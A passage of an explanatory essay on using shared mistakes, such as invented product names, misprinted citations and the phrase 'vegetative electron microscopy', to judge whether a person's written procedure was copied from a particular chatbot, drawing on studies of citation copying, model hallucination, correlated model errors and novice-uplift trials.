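  = (45 / 196) × (4,104 / 4,255)  ≈  0.22
```

This is almost the same as the simple estimate. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) gives an intuitive reason. The average misprint was copied 151/45 times, or about 3.4. Authors who copy without checking can't tell a misprinted reference from a correct one, so they should copy correct ones about as often. There should then be about 3.4 copies for each reference taken from the original, which means that about one reference in 4.4, or 23%, was taken from the original. A further correction, made because the chain began with a correct reference, lowers the estimate for the cited paper to 17%. The headline figure was that only about 20% of citing authors had read the original.

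### Copying is easier to show than not reading

An author can read a paper carefully and still copy the reference from another list to save typing, so a copied misprint shows where the reference came from but not what the author had read. Simkin and Roychowdhury answered this objection by arguing that, before the internet, copying a reference from another list took nearly as much effort as typing it from the original, and that anyone who used a misprinted reference to look up the paper would probably have noticed the error. They also defined "reader" generously, to include anyone who had at least consulted a trustworthy source for the reference. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, they conceded that non-reading cannot be rigorously proved, but still used "non-reader" for anyone who copied. Their figures are better taken as estimates of copying alone. Likewise, a dyer who copied "Brenvale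 salt" from a chatbot may also have read three manuals.

Other critics pointed out that some misprints are much more likely than others. About two-thirds of the distinct misprints were simple slips, such as one wrong digit, one missing digit, or two neighbouring digits in the wrong order. A typical reference has just over fifty possible slips of this kind, so Simkin and Roychowdhury replaced their chance of 1 in 10,000 with 1 in 50. At that rate, the most popular misprint should have appeared about four times among the 196 misprinted citations, but it appeared 78 times. Without copying, the chance of this particular slip would have to be about 0.4, which they considered extremely unlikely.

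Simkin and Roychowdhury's conclusion held because 78 is so much larger than four. With a single match between two authors' misprints, raising the estimated probability of coincidence from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50 would make the evidence against chance 200 times weaker. They did not measure how likely each slip was, and said that the question deserved further work. An investigator comparing one notebook with one chatbot would need to answer it.

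The data had two other weaknesses that could affect a criminal case. First, the database had introduced some of the errors. Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 misprinted citations against the printed articles and found that 16 were correct there. A police transcript of a handwritten recipe could introduce errors in the same way. Second, some authors repeated their own misprints. Papers that shared an author with an earlier one accounted for 39 of the repeated misprints, and counting each such group once raised the simple estimate of the share of citers who had read the original paper from 23% to 29%.

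When the two researchers extended the method to twelve well-known physics papers, their simulations put the share of citing authors who had consulted the original anywhere from 10% to 49%, depending on the paper. They argued that chance could explain this spread and that a single figure of about 20% fitted all twelve.

A repeated misprint also does little to identify which paper an author copied. If 77 other papers contain the same wrong page number, the author could have copied it from any of those already in print. An error that arose only once can still be common, so an investigator would need to know how many sources the suspect could have taken it from.

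### What a single notebook lacks

Both methods need many comparable mistakes. Each Colombian exam had between about 45,000 and 405,000 candidates, who all chose from the same printed options. The Kosterlitz and Thouless paper had thousands of citations, each meant to give the same few numbers. In both cases the researchers knew the right answer, could list the wrong ones, and could count how many people gave each.

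After a single attack, investigators may have only one notebook. Unlike examiners, they can't compare it with the work of a class of 400 who wrote out the same procedure under supervision, and a recipe has no printed list of wrong options. The dyer could have misnamed the salt in many ways, or made a mistake about the water, the temperature or the order of the steps. There may be a few dozen similar recipes online, but if their writers copied from one another, as the physicists copied citations, an error found in ten of them may have come from one person.

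A chatbot, by contrast, can produce thousands of cotton-dyeing recipes in an afternoon. The detective could use those to measure how often the chatbot writes "Brenvale salt", but would have to collect recipes from other sources to find out how often the name occurs elsewhere.

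## The mistakes models make in procedures, and which ones users carry over

A thousand cotton-dyeing recipes written by a chatbot will contain many mistakes, but few as conspicuous as "Brenvale salt". Most will be ordinary faults of a badly written recipe, and users would correct many of them as soon as they tried to dye a shirt. To judge whether a mistake could serve as a marker error, an investigator needs to know how models come to make it and whether a user would have kept it.

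### Five ways to spoil a recipe

A sound recipe might tell the dyer to wash the cotton, soak it in three litres of warm water with a fixing salt, simmer it in the dye for an hour and rinse it. A chatbot's version could contain any of these faults:

- *An invented material or reference.* The recipe calls for Brenvale salt, or cites page 212 of a dyeing manual that has 90 pages.
- *A wrong quantity.* The three litres of water become thirty.
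- *An impossible or misordered step.* The dyer has to rinse the cloth before the colour has fixed, or simmer it in a dye bath that the recipe prepares two steps later.
- *A missing step.* Nothing tells the dyer to wash the cloth first, so the colour doesn't take where the cotton is greasy.
- *An unneeded addition.* The dyer must stir clockwise only, which does no harm and no good.

*BioPRM* (2026), which describes a method of checking protocols by computer, classifies procedural mistakes differently. It gives each faulty step one main label: action, object, parameter (such as a quantity) or state. It doesn't count a step as faulty merely because an earlier one went wrong. Investigators would do well to count the same way. If a chatbot writes "thirty litres" in step two and tells the dyer to find an enormous pot in step three, a notebook with both details contains only one independent mistake,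 because the pot's size follows from the quantity.

*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds two faults that only show up on close reading. One is a contradiction between distant steps, such as preparing four shirts and later dyeing six. The other is vagueness, such as "an appropriate amount" of salt. Vagueness is nearly useless as a marker of copying, because the dyer has to supply the missing figure rather than copying it from the model.

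People make these mistakes too. Li and colleagues collected 259 faulty protocols written by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, and had experts correct them. So an investigator can't tell from the kind of mistake alone whether a person or a model made it.

### Why models make them

Kalai and colleagues, who traced hallucinations to rare facts and to tests that reward guessing, also prove that a model can be expected to make false statements even if every sentence in its training text was true. Kalai and colleagues begin with an easier task than writing, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible falsehoods. A model assigns a probability to every statement, so an examiner can read its verdicts off those probabilities, counting the likelier statements as "valid" and the rest as "errors".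 The rate of wrong verdicts then sets a floor for the rate of false statements in the model's own writing:

```
rate of false statements  ≥  about 2 × rate of wrong verdicts
```

If the verdicts on statements about fixing salts are wrong 10% of the time, at least about 20% of what the model writes about fixing salts will be false. (The exact formula subtracts two corrections. One is small when falsehoods far outnumber truths, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The other is small when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, which Kalai and colleagues argue is roughly so before developers train it further to answer requests.)

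Models are least reliable on rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training can reduce hallucinations, so the figure doesn't apply directly to a finished chatbot.

Thousands of dyeing recipes include washing the cloth, but the right salt for one unusual dye might appear in a single leaflet. We should expect a chatbot to get the common steps right and make mistakes in the details that few people have written about. Those mistakes should also look plausible. Models learn spelling patterns well, so a product they invent will usually have a well-formed name. If the notebook contains "Brenvlae salt", the dyer probably swapped the letters when copying the name.

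Tests that reward guessing also affect the form of a mistake. Kalai and colleagues point out that a bluff tends to be specific, such as "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn". A chatbot trained to do well on such tests may write "two spoonfuls" when the honest answer is that the amount depends on the dye. The specific amount can mislead the dyer, but it also gives an investigator a detail to look for in a notebook.

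This theory is about false statements, and a recipe can leave out the washing without stating anything false. Omissions may have a simpler cause. People who write recipes leave out what they expect their readers to know, and a model trained on those recipes may learn to do the same. *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that plan work for laboratory robots, notes that procedures written by models often lack volumes, concentrations or times.

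Models put steps in the wrong order because a short instruction can stand for several actions. Hsu and colleagues give the example of sealing a plate of samples, for which a robot must fetch the plate, carry it to the sealing machine and start the machine. Some machines must also be open before anything goes in and closed before they run. To get the order right, the model has to track the location and condition of everything involved.

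Unneeded additions can come from general advice applied in the wrong place. In *LabOPBench* (2026), a test of laboratory decision-making, experts sorted the errors of three leading models into six categories, one of which was using generic laboratory rules instead of the evidence in the case. A chatbot might likewise add vinegar to a recipe for dyeing cotton because many recipes for dyeing wool include it. A person who had only dyed wool might make the same mistake.

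### How often the mistakes occur

Poon, Goneos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding*, gave ten AI systems the documents for ten laboratory protocols, all of them methods of preparing samples for gene sequencing. Each system had to reconstruct the materials and the order of work. Software compared the 100 results with reference answers that a human expert had approved, and recorded whether each result contained at least one discrepancy of each kind:

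| Discrepancy | Results that had it, out of 100 | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty intermediate product | 100 | Wrong parts, or parts wrongly arranged, at some stage of the work |
| Faulty connection | 100 | A wrong link between steps, or a wrong choice of what to keep and what to discard |
| Missing information | 88 | Required content from the documents was absent or incomplete |
| Unsupported addition | 77 | Content that the documents did not support and that was not optional |
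| Wrong operation or target | 24 | A wrong action, or an action on the wrong material |
| Wrong orientation | 8 | A component the wrong way round |

These figures sound worse than they are. A result with one small omission counts the same as one with twenty, and the categories overlap, because a mistake about an intermediate product can also produce a faulty connection. Poon and colleagues warn that the software may penalise a valid reconstruction that differs from the reference, so an "unsupported addition" could be a sensible extra step. The systems were also rebuilding a protocol from documents they had been given, while a dyer usually asks a chatbot for a recipe without supplying any.

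In a further test, closer to the dyer's situation, three models had to work out the final product of each of 20 protocols, once from the documents and once from the protocol's name alone. With the documents, 13 of the 60 answers were exactly right. With the name alone, only 8 were, although those answers were closer to the truth on average. This roughly fits Kalai and colleagues' theory, which predicts answers that are broadly right but wrong in some details.

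People made errors too. Before the test, Poon and colleagues checked the existing reference answers, which had been compiled by hand, and confirmed 69 problems, 54 of which they attributed to the compilers. In another case, the error came from the published protocol, whose supplement printed one component with the first letter missing. A model that copied the component exactly would have made the same error as any person who did so.

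Hsu and colleagues had five models from 2025 write a procedure for a routine laboratory test rather than reconstruct one, working either alone or as a team of specialised agents. Nine of the ten plans had the right quantities when the request supplied them, but only three of ten did when the request gave only the goal and the models had to work the quantities out. A novice is more likely to give only the goal, so the rate of wrong quantities in ordinary use may be nearer to seven in ten than one in ten.

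GPT-5 produced a correct plan at the first attempt in three of the four settings. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in one setting after two rounds of correction, and the other three models never succeeded within three rounds. Part of this gap arose because every model except GPT-5 broke a rule about how to phrase the steps. The answer key was also a GPT-5 plan that a biologist had approved, which may have favoured GPT-5 wherever more than one plan was acceptable.

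None of these studies gave the same writing task to successive generations of models, so they can't show how quickly such mistakes are becoming rarer. GPT-5's results are weak evidence of progress, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out some weeks later and did worse. The considerably newer models that Poon and colleagues tested in 2026 still reconstructed the final product exactly in only three to five of 20 protocols. Li and colleagues planted 2,000 defects in sound protocols and asked models to find them. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly classified about 80% of the missing steps but only 48% of the contradictions between steps. This tested reading rather than writing, but a model that overlooks a contradiction in someone else's protocol may well write one itself.

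A decline in strange mistakes would leave investigators with much less evidence of copying. Suppose an old chatbot's dyeing recipes contain three strange mistakes on average and a new one's contain 0.3. If the mistakes occur independently, about 95% of the old chatbot's recipes contain at least one, but only about 26% of the new one's do. Most notebooks copied from the new chatbot would then have no strange mistake to match.

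A poor answer may contain nothing that an investigator could use, because an answer can be unhelpful without saying anything false. The experts in *LabOPBench* examined 266 answers that scored below full marks. They attached an error label to 159 and found no clearly identifiable error in the other 107.

### From the screen to the notebook

An error in a model's output can be matched to a user's notes only if it carries over into them. Nobody seems to have measured this retention (written *c*) directly, but several studies provide indirect evidence.

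Some mistakes, such as invented citation details, are easy to overlook. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), experts looked for errors in a model's answers about scholarly articles. The answers referred to page 13 of a ten-page article and to "table 19" where there were only four tables. Without prompting, the experts rarely noticed invented citation details. One did so by chance, because the model had got the expert's own name wrong. When the researchers supplied a list of error types to look for, five experts found such details.

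If experts overlook an invented reference, a novice is likely to copy it. A reference also has no effect on the work, so a dyer can follow a procedure called the "Tarrow method" for years without finding out that no method by that name exists.

Other evidence suggests that users change much of what they receive from models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on written biology problems as novices with only the internet. Yet the models alone often did better than novices using them. The novices were either losing good material before they submitted their answers or not asking the models for it. An investigator therefore can't assume that a notebook records the chatbot's best answer, or that every mistake in it began with the chatbot.

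The largest experiment on novices in a real laboratory is a trial run by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that used harmless materials to simulate work that could be misused. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

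The main measure was whether people completed a sequence of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps, but none of the differences in task success was statistically significant when the analysis included everyone.

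One task required participants to select DNA fragments and reagents (the substances used in a reaction). Hong and colleagues report that the models frequently suggested wrong ones. The AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups submitted correct requests at similar rates. The AI group therefore took longer to get from a first request to a correct one, plausibly because of the models' bad advice.

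But the trial doesn't show how often a model's wrong suggestion led to a wrong request. Hong and colleagues plot the time to each participant's first request and first correct request, but don't report how many requests repeated a model's mistake. A wrong request might have come from a website, a misreading of a correct answer, or a guess. Some participants may also have rejected wrong suggestions.

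The researchers kept the chat logs, requests and laboratory notebooks needed to find out. Someone could list every wrong material that a model recommended in the logs and check whether the same participant then asked for it. The share that appeared in the requests would estimate retention at the ordering stage, and the share that appeared in the notebooks would estimate retention in written methods.

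Even that estimate would not cover Brenvale salt. Participants ordered from a fixed list, so they could not have ordered a product that did not exist. The trial is informative about real materials that are wrong for the job, which a novice can order and use without noticing the mistake. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise an incorrect answer. If so, they could retain a large share of such mistakes until an experiment fails.

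Participants could also switch between models at any time, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so one participant's method could easily have come from several sources. The models are now dated. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the trial a snapshot of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues say that newer tools specialised in biology make significantly fewer errors when writing protocols.

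A smaller trial supports this. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025), a pilot study funded by Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared novices with and without access to ChatGPT. It had only ten participants, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Incorrect answers delayed some participants, which means that they acted on the mistakes for a while before abandoning them. A notebook from the first week of such a project would therefore probably contain more of the chatbot's mistakes than one from the last week.

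### What success removes

A medieval scribe could copy a senseless word, finish the book and pass the error on to the next scribe, but a dyer who follows a senseless instruction ruins the shirt. If the dyer keeps trying until the cloth comes out red, they must have corrected the mistakes that prevented it, and any mistakes left in the recipe are mostly harmless.

No study appears to have measured this *selection effect*, but we can see how it would work by following one recipe with six mistakes:

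| Chatbot's mistake | What happens when the dyer tries it | Where it may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Brenvale salt | No shop sells it, so the dyer buys another salt | First draft, search history, emails to suppliers |
| Thirty litres of water | The cloth comes out pale pink | Notes on the first attempt |
| Rinsing before the colour fixes | The colour goes down the drain | Notes on the second attempt |
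| No instruction to wash the cloth | The colour is patchy | A photograph of a patchy shirt |
| Stirring clockwise only | Nothing | Final recipe |
| The name "Tarrow method" | Nothing | Final recipe |

Some of the mistakes that users carry over are stronger evidence than others. An invented name such as the "Tarrow method" is unusual enough to investigate. Stirring clockwise is a habit that people also learn from relatives, so an investigator would need to know how many human-written recipes recommend it.

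The value of *c* therefore depends on which document the investigator has. For example, a chatbot might recommend Brenvale salt to 100 dyers, 80 of whom copy the name into a first draft. Forty of the 100 eventually produce a good red cloth, and two of those forty still name the salt in their final recipe. Retention is 0.8 for first drafts but 0.05 for the final recipes of successful dyers.

Confusing the two figures could mislead a detective badly. A first draft that doesn't mention Brenvale salt is moderately good evidence that its author never received the name, because four in five of those who received it wrote it down. But the same omission from a successful dyer's final recipe is almost no evidence, because 95% of successful dyers who received the name would have dropped it.

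Low retention compounds the problem that newer models make fewer mistakes. The old chatbot averages three strange mistakes per recipe and the new one averages 0.3. If one mistake in ten survives into the final version, about 26% of final recipes from the old chatbot would contain at least one of its mistakes, compared with 3% from the new one.

The same effect operates across cases. Successful attacks are more likely than failed plots to have started from a sound method, or to have involved someone able to fix a poor one. Researchers who studied only the methods behind successful attacks would therefore underestimate how often models make serious mistakes. When police interrupt a plot early, they may find the first draft of the method with its mistakes uncorrected.

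Records of failure are also valuable when the attacker eventually succeeded. Researchers in the Active Site trial recorded a participant's first request for materials, first correct request and final result as separate steps. The request log therefore distinguishes a participant who ordered correctly at once from one who first ordered the wrong thing, which the final results alone would not. In a criminal case, orders, returns, discarded drafts and dated notes on failed attempts could also reveal a mistake that was later corrected, and their dates might show whether it entered the project before or after the suspect began using a chatbot.

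If someone succeeded but their notes contain a mistake that would have made the method fail, investigators need to explain the discrepancy. If the dyer's cloth is a perfect red but the recipe calls for Brenvale salt, the dyer can't have followed the recipe as written. The page may be an abandoned draft, or the dyer may have used another salt without correcting the notes. The shared mistake could still be good evidence that the page came from the chatbot, but investigators would have to look elsewhere for the method that dyed the cloth.

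## How distinctive a mistake is: the chance that it came from elsewhere

A dyer who never used the suspected chatbot could still have "Brenvale salt" in a notebook. The dyer may have garbled a real name, read the same faulty page that taught the chatbot, asked a different chatbot, or found a web page with the suspected chatbot's answer on it. We call *q* the chance of finding the mistake in a protocol that doesn't come from the suspected model. A mistake is more distinctive when *q* is smaller.

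### Real names that look invented

Before estimating *q*, the detective has to show that Brenvale salt doesn't exist, which can be hard. The closest measurement comes from programming. Programmers download ready-made code, called packages, by name from public registries, and models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and collected 199,840 answers. An invented package is a good stand-in for an invented salt because the model has no list of options to choose from and anyone can check whether the name exists.

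Early versions of the study compared the models' package names with lists from 2025. In November 2026 Churilov rechecked the names against the live registries, and every model's error rate fell by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count of invented names dropped from 1,394 to 1,098. In 189 of the 296 discarded cases, the model had correctly used the name a package has inside a program, which differs from its name in the registry. Another 51 were real packages missing from the old lists, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. After the corrections, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages that each model mentioned were invented.

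A dyeing product could also have two names. If the tin says "Brenvale salt" but wholesalers list the contents under a chemical name, a detective who searches only the wholesalers' catalogues will wrongly conclude that the chatbot invented the name.

Real scholarly references can also be mistaken for invented ones. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked references from ten models against three large databases. A second check of 75 references that had failed found that eight were real. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses a web archive to distinguish dead web addresses that once worked from those that never existed. A detective could use the same method to look for a defunct supplier's website.

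The date of the check matters too. Of the 2,282 distinct names that Churilov's models invented, 25 had been registered as real packages about six months later. If a company launches a Brenvale salt next spring, the product still won't have existed when the notebook's author wrote the name down.

### People who make the same mistake

Models learn from human writing, and many of their mistakes are ones that people make without a model's help. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) used 3,202 exam questions with data on how many students had picked each of the four options. When a model answered wrongly, it chose the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. A chatbot that confuses two common dyeing salts may therefore be making a common beginner's mistake.

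A person can also produce an invented package name by mistyping a real one. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of those are one character away from a real package. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Rust, a less popular programming language. Excluding cases where a model had misused a real name, about 41% of the invented names in the models' answers were within two characters of a real one, and many differed only by a missing hyphen.

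The detective should therefore look for the real name closest to the marker error. If a shop sells "Brenvane salt", then "Brenvale salt" is probably a misreading of the label, which the dyer could have made without a chatbot.

Protocols written before chatbots existed help show how often people make a mistake unaided. For example, *GhostCite* (2026), a study of citation errors, notes that scientists cited non-existent works long before language models. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the error rate from before chatbots as a baseline. They searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and recorded the share that matched no known publication. The share was fairly steady until late 2022 and then climbed. They attribute only the increase to models, and estimate that models invented 146,932 references in 2025 across the four collections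 they studied.

The researchers don't claim to know which individual references a model invented, because some of the unmatched ones would have been there anyway. A detective with only one notebook has a similar problem. If "Brenvale salt" also appears in recipes from 2015, the dyer could have got it without a model, even if chatbots produce the term today.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique, yet by April 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 scientific papers, according to *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025). A Russian chemist had noticed it in 2022. Retraction Watch (2025), a website that follows problems in scientific publishing, describes how fraud investigators came to treat the phrase as a "fingerprint" of paper mills, businesses that produce fake research papers.

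Snoswell and colleagues found that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have arisen twice, neither time from a chatbot, although it looks like an ideal conjunctive error because it's hard to imagine two people inventing it separately. In the 1950s the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed two articles in columns, and the software that later digitised them read straight across the gap, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The second origin was probably a mistranslation. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and two Iranian papers used the English phrase in 2017 and 2019.

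To find out whether models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original articles to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", whereas the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. By comparing what is known about the models' training texts, the researchers identified Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, as the most likely source. (The test shows that the models had absorbed the phrase. It doesn't show how often they would write it for someone who simply asked about microscopes.)

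If the phrase appears in a 2024 paper, it could have come from any of several chatbots, a bad translation or an earlier paper. Someone who drafts in Farsi could easily have made the translation error, while someone who knows only Portuguese could not. So *q* depends on the suspect as well as the mistake. A detective should find out which languages the dyer reads, and whether "Brenvale" could be a mistranslation or a scanning error in any of them.

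Publishers disagreed about whether the phrase was wrong. When Retraction Watch asked Elsevier about a paper on bacterial cellulose, the company defended the phrase as a shorter way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but it later issued a correction. If a suspect's lawyer offers a similar defence of "Brenvale salt", the detective will need a dyer to rebut it.

An examiner can look for a shared source by searching texts older than the model, including badly scanned ones. If one version of the model makes the mistake and its predecessor doesn't, the source may have entered the training text between the two, which would narrow the dates to search. If the examiner finds a source, the notebook and the chatbot may each have taken the mistake from it. A failed search proves less than a successful one, because most developers don't publish their training texts.

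### Names that several models invent

If rival chatbots also recommend Brenvale salt, the match is only weak evidence that the method came from the suspected one. Churilov measured this kind of overlap with the *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of names that both models invented divided by the number that at least one of them invented. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini invented 1,005 different names between them and had 344 in common, so their similarity is 344/1,005, or 0.342. That was the highest of the ten pairs, while the lowest was 0.173 and the mean was 0.219.

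It's tempting to read 0.219 as the chance that a name invented by one model is also on the other's list, but that chance is higher. If J is the Jaccard similarity and the two lists are equally long, the share of one list that also appears on the other is:

```
2J / (1 + J)  =  2 × 0.219 / 1.219  ≈  0.36
```

For DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini it is about half. An investigator who has traced an invented package to one model should therefore expect to find it on another model's list more than a third of the time. The lists cover 40,000 questions, so two models may have invented the same name in answer to different questions. But Churilov asked each model each question only once, and asking again would probably have produced more shared names.

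The 104 names that all five models invented are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 times that a model named a non-existent package, or 42%. Part of this is automatic, because a name that all five models invented must have at least five mentions. Still, these names averaged 26 mentions each, while the others averaged fewer than two. The mistakes that a model makes most often are therefore also the ones that other models are most likely to share.

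Churilov suggests two reasons why models invent the same names. First, their developers collect much of the same public text, so the models learn the same loose or informal names. Second, models extend naming conventions too far. If many real fixing salts had names ending in "-vale", several chatbots might invent "Brenvale" even if no page contained it.

Models share some kinds of mistake more than others. In the Rust study, they often treated a real component of the language as if it were a separate package. The mean similarity between models was about 0.44 for those mistakes but only 0.16 for other invented names. About three-quarters of those other names were each produced by only one model. Spracklen and colleagues, whose questions Churilov reused, had found 81% in an earlier group of models. The dyeing equivalent of misplacing a real component is a recipe that calls for a real salt in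 the wrong place. Several chatbots are likely to share that confusion, so it would be a worse marker than a salt that doesn't exist.

### Why test questions exaggerate the overlap

Larger studies of shared mistakes have mostly used multiple-choice tests, and their figures suggest that a shared mistake is much weaker evidence of copying. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, 349 models agreed on 42.3% of their joint mistakes, against 12.7% at random.

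Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If the same is true of recipes, newer chatbots will make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A detective who tests models from five companies may therefore have fewer than five independent models.

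But a model that misses a four-option exam question has only three wrong answers to choose from, one of which is often especially plausible, while a model that invents a salt can call it almost anything. A 60% agreement rate on an exam therefore doesn't mean that 60% of a chatbot's invented salts will appear in other chatbots' recipes. Liu and colleagues found that agreement depends on the format even within exams. When models chose among the letters A to D, the correlation between the wrong options they favoured and those that students favoured was between 0.28 and 0.37 for the main models tested. It fell to between 0.13 and 0.18 when the researchers instead measured how likely each model was to write out the full text of each answer.

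Numerical forecasts can exaggerate the overlap even more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 settled forecasting questions. The models' errors had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three behave like a single oracle with some noise.

The definition of an error inflates this figure. Spiro counts a "yes" outcome as 1 and a "no" as 0, and subtracts the outcome from the forecast. Two models' errors on a question therefore both contain the same outcome, and will tend to rise and fall together even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose that half of the events happen, and that two people who never read the questions each pick a random number between 0 and 1 as their forecast. The correlation between their errors is:

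```
variance of outcomes / (variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts)
  =  (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12)  =  0.75
```

The three models did better than random guessers, so 0.75 isn't the right baseline for them. But the example shows that a correlation near 0.77 needn't mean two models have copied, or even share, a single idea. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported among human forecasters, but that research probably measured errors differently.

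Free text is the better comparison for a protocol, and Naser's references suggest that models seldom invent the same longer text. Titles given by only one of the ten models matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles given by two models and 95.6% for titles given by three or more. An invented title can take many more forms than a package name of one or two words, so a fictitious dyeing manual with an author, a title and a year would probably be a more distinctive marker than "Brenvale salt".

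### Pages that repeat a chatbot's mistake

The dyer may have copied the recipe from a forum where someone else had posted the suspected chatbot's answer. The match would then still be good evidence that the text originally came from the chatbot, but not that the dyer had used it.

An examiner would search for the marker, use web archives to date each page that contains it, and compare the rest of each page with both the notebook and the chatbot's answers. If a page is older than the notebook but newer than the chatbot, the dyer could plausibly have taken the marker from that page rather than directly from the chatbot.

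Such pages are becoming more common, at least in science. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works listed in Google Scholar, a search engine for research, only because other papers cite them. They also tracked 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions, and estimate that 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Developers often train models on open-access papers, so later models can learn one model's invention. A mistake that only one chatbot made in 2024 may be common to five by 2027. The detective therefore needs the value of *q* at the time the notebook was written, and testing today's chatbots may not give it.

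Publicity also spreads mistakes. Churilov's list of shared names was public by accident from April to November 2026, and news articles about "vegetative electron microscopy" now contain the phrase. If newspapers report the Brenvale case, a later search will find hundreds of pages about the salt, and the detective should leave them out of the count because they were published too late to have misled the dyer.

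### Searching a reference set

To estimate *q*, the detective needs a *reference set*, a collection of protocols from other sources. Suppose the set contains 300 cotton-dyeing recipes and none mentions Brenvale salt. Then *q* is unlikely to be large, because if the name occurred in 5% of such recipes, 300 independent ones would almost certainly include it at least once. But *q* could still be above zero, since the 301st recipe might contain the name.

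The *rule of three* makes this exact. If the mistake occurs in a share *q* of protocols, the chance that *n* independent protocols all lack it is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The largest *q* that would still leave a 5% chance of finding nothing is approximately:

```
q  ≈  3 / n
```

(The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) If none of 300 recipes contains the mistake, *q* is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. The rule, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, works well for samples of more than about 30. If one of the recipes contains the mistake, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 recipes.

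Doctors use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine such trials, recommends first checking how thoroughly anyone looked for the effect. Similarly, a search for "Brenvale salt" would miss "Brenvale fixative", "brenvale-salt" and a scanned page where text-recognition software misread the name as "Brenva1e", which would make *q* look smaller than it is.

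Showing that *q* is very small requires a large collection of recipes. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the detective would need about 30,000 independent recipes, none containing the name, and there may not be that many cotton-dyeing recipes in the world.

Web pages are a particularly bad source of independent recipes, because their authors copy from one another. Suppose that 200 of the 300 recipes are copies of five blog posts. If those posts don't mention Brenvale salt, the copies probably won't either, so the 200 pages amount to roughly five observations. The detective then has about 105 independent recipes, and the limit rises from 1% to 2.9%. If all 300 pages were copies of one recipe, they would show only that one author didn't make the mistake.

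The detective can find the copies by looking for pages that share odd errors or long runs of wording, as an editor does when grouping manuscripts, and then count each group once. This count is cautious because a copyist may also introduce mistakes that the original lacked.

The recipes must also resemble what the dyer might have read or written. Silk recipes are of little use if the notebook is about cotton, as are English recipes if the dyer reads only Polish. Recipes written before chatbots existed can't have come from the suspected model, but a collection made up only of these would leave out rival models, one of the most likely alternative sources.

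The remedy is to measure people and rival models separately and combine the results. Suppose that 30% of comparable dyers who don't use the suspected chatbot use a rival, which writes "Brenvale salt" in 5% of its recipes, and that four in five of its users keep the name in their first draft. The name then appears in 4% of the first drafts that come from the rival. For the other 70% of dyers, the detective has the 1% limit from 300 independent recipes:

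```
q  ≤  0.3 × 0.04  +  0.7 × 0.01  =  0.019
```

The total chance is about 1 in 50, nearly twice the figure from the human recipes alone. Collecting ten times as many human recipes and still finding no Brenvale salt would lower the total only to about 1.3%, because most of the remaining chance would come from the rival chatbot.

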